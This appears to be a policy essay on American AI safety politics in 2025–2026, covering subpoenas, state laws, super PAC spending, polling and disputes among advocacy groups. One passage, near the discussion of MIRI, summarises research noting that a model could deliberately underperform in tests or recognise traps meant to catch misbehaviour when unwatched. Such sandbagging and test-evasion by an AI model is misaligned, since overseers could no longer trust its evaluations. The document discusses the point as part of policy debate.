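While OpenAI was looking for legislation it could support, its lawyers were demanding documents from some of the campaigners who wanted stronger legislation. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing the company over its planned restructuring. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence, to several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project.

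In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home that August. OpenAI requested information about Musk's involvement with Encode and documents about SB 53, a bill Encode was then trying to get through the California legislature. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said his group's subpoena required it to list the journalists, congressional offices and others it had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Both men denied that Musk was funding their organisations.

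Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief that supported Musk, and that the company had good reason to ask who was behind its critics. That could justify questions about Musk's money, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for documents about a safety bill, which was not the subject of the lawsuit. SB 53 still became law a few weeks after the subpoenas, but a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and its contacts may become more cautious about writing to it.

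### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Critics have long accused the leading laboratories of supporting regulation to keep out competitors. In August 2026, Amodei responded that people do not have to choose between accepting regulation that concentrates power and distributing AI as widely as possible, including through open models (Fortune, 2026).

The revenue thresholds are strong evidence against the charge, at least for the laws passed so far. The main duties in the three state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the July version of FRONTIER reserved its heaviest duties for much larger companies. The thresholds also favour some well-funded challengers, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has much revenue.

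The cost of complying also seems too low to protect large companies from smaller rivals. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million. That would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that has just reached California's $500 million threshold and 0.02% for a company with $10 billion. Even for the smaller company, the audit would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. A long wait for approval could protect large companies, because a company with one product may run out of money while a larger rival sells its older models.

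The lobbying record also does not fit well with the charge that SB 1047 would have protected the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic came closest to supporting it, and only after Wiener had weakened it.

The charge is more convincing when applied to the conditions companies now attach to their support. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a law requires little change from its supporters and may require more from a less careful rival. It can also benefit the public by stopping that rival from gaining an advantage through carelessness. Preemption is harder to defend this way because it protects every developer from future state rules, whether or not its models are safe. Letting companies choose and pay evaluators who certify themselves is also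 harder to defend. The large companies seem to gain more from the limits they attach to regulation than from the duties it creates.

### Who pays the advocates

The advocates also have wealthy backers. The largest funder of work on catastrophic risk is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who co-founded the institute, is another major donor to the field. The ethics groups depend more on older foundations. For example, the Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations support many American groups.

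Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Opponents use such links to suggest that the safety campaign serves Anthropic's interests. The reaction to the leaked draft is evidence against the cruder version of this claim, since some of the draft's fiercest critics came from the safety movement. A subtler problem is that a few donors can decide which demands get paid staff.

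Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded Public First, a network of political committees that has received money from Anthropic's leadership. Amodei thanked Carson, among others, for commenting on drafts of his June essay. Americans for Responsible Innovation has nevertheless opposed the kind of preemption in Anthropic's draft bill.

### Two networks of political committees

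Public First's main rival is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Both work mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections but cannot give money to a candidate or coordinate their spending with one.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
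| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | Dario Amodei ($1m); Anthropic, through an associated nonprofit |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | More than $8.1m against him | About $15m for him |

Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The headline is slightly misleading, because Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the money went to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives money for other work can save its unrestricted donations for elections.

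Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised the Intercept's finding that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

By late June, the safety side had spent nearly $28 million in the primaries, compared with $22 million by groups that favour lighter regulation, according to figures from Transformer cited by Fortune (2026). However, Leading the Future had much more in reserve.

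### The Bores race and the November elections

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores warned the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

The result is poor evidence that industry money defeated a safety candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, and that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. (Sledge's total for the two networks, $21.3 million, is a little lower than Stan's figures imply.) Lasher had other advantages, including the support of the retiring congressman. A separate committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former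 mayor, spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Spending against Bores and for Lasher totalled about $18 million, not far from the $15 million spent for Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) expressed doubt that Bores's defeat would make future candidates avoid the issue, and Bores told the Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

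AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reported, citing writer Molly White's tracker. They grew more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two committees linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

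Committees can hide a poor record by giving money to candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that served as a model for the AI ones. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its success rate was 91% overall (84 out of 92), but 56% in the races where its money might have changed the result. Even the lower figure doesn't measure influence, because nobody knows how many of the ten would have won without Fairshake's help.

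Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described voters' anger about data centres as one of the causes. That anger does not show support for testing AI models, because people can oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise without having an opinion on who should audit a laboratory. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cited. This suggests that party mattered more in those races than a candidate's position on AI.

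Campaigners tried to make candidates commit to safety regulation before the vote. In October the advocacy group Guardrails Action wrote to warn them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not support it, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The letter came less than four weeks before the election, which left little time to organise against anyone who refused. Such a threat is more likely to work on newly elected members thinking about their next campaign.

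A large reserve of money can also discourage a legislator from introducing a bill, which election results would not show and the public would never hear about. Several members of Congress were not deterred, and after the election they published bills that were stricter than anything Leading the Future wanted. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If other donors agree, the networks may put more of their money into lobbying, which attracts less attention than television advertisements.

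### What the polls asked

Polls usually find support for AI safety rules, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that SB 1047 would require companies to test powerful models for safety, and most supported it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce described the same bill as one that could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from state bureaucrats, and more people opposed it than supported it. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, since the bill did not apply to start-ups that spent less than its thresholds, but the institute's question did not mention the costs.

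Advocates used a similar technique in 2026. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported a poll, publicised by the Tech Oversight Project, in the districts of the federal bill's two main sponsors. It found that 56% of Jay Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk". In Lori Trahan's district, 63% said the same about their own state's laws. Few people would favour weakening a law against catastrophes, and some might have answered differently if asked whether one national law should replace many state laws. The poll also concerned preemption, so it does not show that voters want a check before release.

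In a 2025 national survey, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development. This is better evidence because the question included a drawback of keeping the rules, but it did not mention testing or specify how much slower development would be.

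None of these questions distinguished between the demands that campaigners and companies disagree about. Someone who wants "safety tests" might be satisfied with a test by the developer, an audit by a firm the developer pays, or a government veto. A more useful poll would specify who tests the model, how long its release might be delayed and what happens if it fails. It would also ask whether the issue could change a person's vote, since legislators have less reason to fear a large majority that cares mostly about other things.

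## Disagreements among the advocates

Advocates of outside checks on AI disagree about which harms to look for, whether audits restrain companies or protect them, and whether any test available now could justify building the most advanced systems.

### Present harms and catastrophic ones

The argument over harms became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Their 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper had warned about the dangers of large language models, and Timnit Gebru had since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

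Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. Their stronger argument seems to be that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software sound like an agent, and so draws blame away from the people who built it. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce.

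The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed discrimination, damage to labour and the concentration of economic power among its concerns, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive". It also argued that nobody knew how capable these systems might become. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design new biochemical weapons, a danger that regulators would address too late if they waited for documented harm.

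The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The pause letter, which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprinted, argued that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues quoted the line with approval, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't make the decisions either. Both sides wanted developers to have to show that their products were safe, but they wanted different evidence. A description of the training data may help explain why a hiring tool marks down women, but it will seldom settle whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

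Data & Society made a milder criticism in May 2026, after the White House announced plans to test frontier models before release. *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* called government oversight long overdue, but objected to relying on "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment". Laboratory tests of a chatbot might not reveal, for example, that an insurer would use it to turn down claims. The institute also wanted audits, impact assessments, privacy protections and monitoring of systems in use. On monitoring, it could cite CAISI, the government's own testing body, which had recently called monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice".

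Catastrophic-risk groups can reply that monitoring comes too late if the first serious misuse kills thousands of people. They can also point out that a government can start by testing a few models, whereas rules for everyone who uses AI are hard to pass, as the Colorado act and AB 1018 showed. But these arguments do not address the institute's other complaint, about who would design the checks. According to early reports, the planned working group would include only officials and companies. Adding independent researchers, unions, consumer advocates and state regulators would have delayed the tests very little.

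### Has one concern displaced the other?

Many critics of the pause letter claimed that fear of future disasters was already taking resources away from present problems. AI as Normal Technology's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* said such worries had "sucked up the oxygen". The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so effort spent on an unlikely catastrophe can't go towards helping people whom AI is already harming.

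One version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk increased the hype, critics would still have to show that the hype reduced work on present harms.

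The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated the dangers of AI. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

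One exception came from the second study, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and a larger third study found no such drop. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect on ordinary readers, at least from a single set of headlines.

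The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. A person can rate every danger highly, but a foundation has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

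Research output is a rough measure of whether work on present harms has disappeared. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,959 as ethics, 2,874 as safety and 609 as a mixture. Ethics research did not disappear, though the count cannot show how much more of it there would have been if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

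The same study found that the two fields seldom work together. In its network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, but about half of the researchers with at least two papers had done some work that touched both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. Not engaging doesn't necessarily mean hostility, since a paper on the accuracy of face recognition has little reason to discuss human extinction. The two fields also share several concerns, including secrecy and weak governance, so researchers may be duplicating one another's work.

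In legislation, the clearest danger to work on discrimination is preemption. When Congress offers frontier safety rules in exchange for overriding state law, a bill about catastrophes can cancel protections for job applicants. Most catastrophic-risk groups opposed the three-year override in the draft that Roll Call described in June 2026, which suggests they are not indifferent to other harms. The failure of AB 1018 is weaker evidence that frontier safety displaces work on discrimination, because hospitals, courts and technology firms had their own reasons to fight the bill and would have done so even if nobody had proposed a frontier bill.

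Catastrophic-risk groups may also have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A group that changes its message for this reason may still promote the same bill, so voters worried about their children's chatbots could end up supporting a law on biological weapons.

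### Whether audits restrain companies or protect them

Some ethics groups doubt that audits are worth demanding. In 2023, as audits were appearing in one bill after another, AI Now Institute argued that they could entrench the power of technology companies and legitimise harmful products. Auditors usually check whether a product works as it should and treats people equally, but seldom consider whether it should be sold at all. For example, if a police force buys face recognition software that makes more mistakes with darker skin, an auditor might find the fault and the company might fix it. The police would then have a more accurate way of tracking everybody, and could cite the audit as evidence that the software is fair.

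An audit can also benefit the audited company commercially. Large firms can pay for one more easily than small firms can, and can cite it when a regulator proposes something stricter. The AI Now Institute observed that consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte were already developing frameworks for this work, so a new industry would have an interest in treating audits as the solution.

The institute drew on a classification by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. An audit is first-party if the company's own staff carry it out, second-party if a contractor it hires does, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company. By that standard, New York City's bias audits are mostly second-party, and so are the yearly audits that Illinois will require, although both laws call the auditors independent. ProPublica's study of COMPAS was a third-party audit, so the reporters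 did not need the company's approval, but they also had no right to see how the software worked.

The case for audits starts from that lack of access, because campaigners cannot show that a product should be banned, or even restricted, if they cannot find out what it does. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* welcomed the spread of audits as a flexible way to increase transparency but warned that companies could use them for show. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) distinguished between certifications, audits and assessments, and discussed the laws and institutions needed to support them.

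New York City's experience supports both positions. More than half of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a warning sign of discrimination, which outsiders could not have known without the city's law. But the employers could keep using the software, and an audit can then make a bad product look respectable because the employer has done everything the law requires.

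AI Now Institute's later work suggests that it objected mainly to audits without consequences. A year after criticising them, it published its sympathetic study of the FDA, an agency that can refuse to let a company sell a product. In September 2026, as AI companies were offering access to more outsiders, its co-executive director Amba Kak asked for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", in remarks to CNBC quoted on the institute's website. Supporters of audits could agree with all of this, but they would still disagree with the institute about whether to start with weak audits. They expect evidence from such audits to build support for strong rules, while the institute fears that the audits will take the place of those rules.

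It is unclear who is right about the order, but a legislature can reduce the risk by deciding in advance what happens after a bad result. Even a well-designed audit cannot settle whether the police should have face recognition at all, which is why the Algorithmic Justice League wants some uses banned.

### First steps and prohibitions

The groups most worried about catastrophe disagree about how much to settle for. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accept modest laws and try to improve them. ARI called California's SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but, in the same document, judged it "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. The three groups argue that passing a law creates a reporting duty, an office to receive the reports and a text that other legislators can build on. Illinois, for example, took California's law and added an audit.

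In a statement published by the California State Senate, the lawmakers behind the three state laws present them as a steady advance from California to New York to Illinois. New York does not fit that account very well, because its legislature had passed a release prohibition before California's law existed. California's modest law raised the standard in California, but New York lowered its own by dropping the prohibition to match.

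The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, thinks first steps of this kind are far from enough. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out its case against relying on tests in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

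A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one. On one set of security problems, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had approved the model because of the 5% result would have been badly wrong, even though the test contained no error.

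Barnett and Thiergart think this problem is solvable in principle for misuse by people. Testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they have advantages such as access to a version without safeguards. The problem is harder with a model that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found, or deliberately do badly in the test. Testers can set traps to see whether it misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the trap. Training such a model or using it inside the company could also be dangerous before testing is finished.

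PauseAI also rejects the idea that passing today's tests would be enough. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* takes a related position but sets two conditions for ending a ban, scientific consensus and public support. A laboratory result could contribute to that consensus but not establish it alone, and no safety test measures public support. According to the institute, the statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

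Supporters of smaller steps can reply that a test may find a danger even if it cannot prove safety. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, and write that test results can help build support for restrictions. A prohibition also requires recognising the forbidden system before it exists, but the two argue that nobody can reliably forecast what a future model will be able to do.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving current applications available. It relies on limits on the scale of training, which inspectors would check partly by tracking AI chips. This avoids having to predict what each model can do, but the limit would have to be low enough to account for improvements in training methods, so it would also stop much harmless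 work. The treaty would also need the agreement of governments that have so far agreed on very little about AI.

Those who want to stop or slow AI development also disagree about how long the halt or slowdown should last. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has asked Congress for an AI agency since 2023, thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, even for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by the United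 States alone. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as one of them told Axios for *First look* (2026).

### How a weak rule becomes permanent

Advocates on both sides worry that a modest law will be the last one. ARI says the danger is greater in Congress than in the states, because state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated law, whereas amending a federal law can take years even when most people agree it needs to change. Congress "could lock in a standard" that cannot keep up with the technology. Drug regulation is a discouraging precedent, because the FDA's 60-day limit for rejecting a drug lasted 24 years.

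A weak law can also last because it satisfies the public's demand for action. Legislators can say they have dealt with AI, and companies can say they comply. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the three enacted laws, as part of the emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. As more states adopt that approach, a stricter bill looks more like an exception, which is the argument OpenAI used in New York.

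ARI proposes letting an agency change which models and developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report. This would help if the law became outdated, but less if it was too weak from the start. The agency could demand a longer safety framework, for example, but could not stop a release unless Congress had given it that power. An expiry date on preemption would be a useful second protection, since Congress would have to return to the subject or let the states act again.

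Some people who favour prohibition also support smaller measures. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a staff member writing in a personal capacity called that bill on evaluation before release "an exciting step" because it would create an institution able to follow what developers were doing. The Future of Life Institute supports a ban on superintelligence and has also welcomed what it called "breakthrough AI safety legislation". PauseAI's British group campaigned for months to find out who had tested a Google model, although it does not think such tests are enough. In practice, groups often differ in what they say after a bill passes, with some celebrating and others warning that the danger has hardly changed.

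### What the coalition left out

The September 2026 letter to the Senate shows how far these groups can act together. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Kokotajlo signed as individuals, alongside organisations such as Common Cause, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative family-policy group. The signatories agreed that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", although such language had divided advocates in 2023.

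They could do so partly because Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories called their demands a minimum. Someone who wants a global halt can support compulsory evaluations, as long as the letter does not say that a model that passes is safe. The letter also does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Some signatories would probably not have signed if it had asked for government approval or a halt.

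The letter does not mention discrimination or labour either. Indifference does not fully explain the omission, because Consumer Reports, one of the signatories, had supported AB 1018. A more likely explanation is that the coalition needed conservatives, and discrimination by AI had become a partisan subject after President Trump attacked Colorado's law. AI Now Institute, DAIR, Data & Society and PauseAI did not sign the letter, nor did any trade union. The letter does not show whether anyone asked them to.

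If Congress enacted exactly what the letter asks for, a job applicant rejected by biased software would gain no new federal right. A company could still try to build superintelligence as long as it met the government's standards. The ethics groups would benefit mainly from the demand that states keep their power to pass stricter laws, because most rules on hiring and lending software come from the states.

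That demand could also divide the coalition. Two days before the letter, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. An advocate who thinks an uncontrollable system may be only a year or two away might accept the loss of those laws to gain a federal power to stop it. An advocate who has spent years on a state's hiring law would give up a protection already in force in exchange for protection against a danger they may consider remote.
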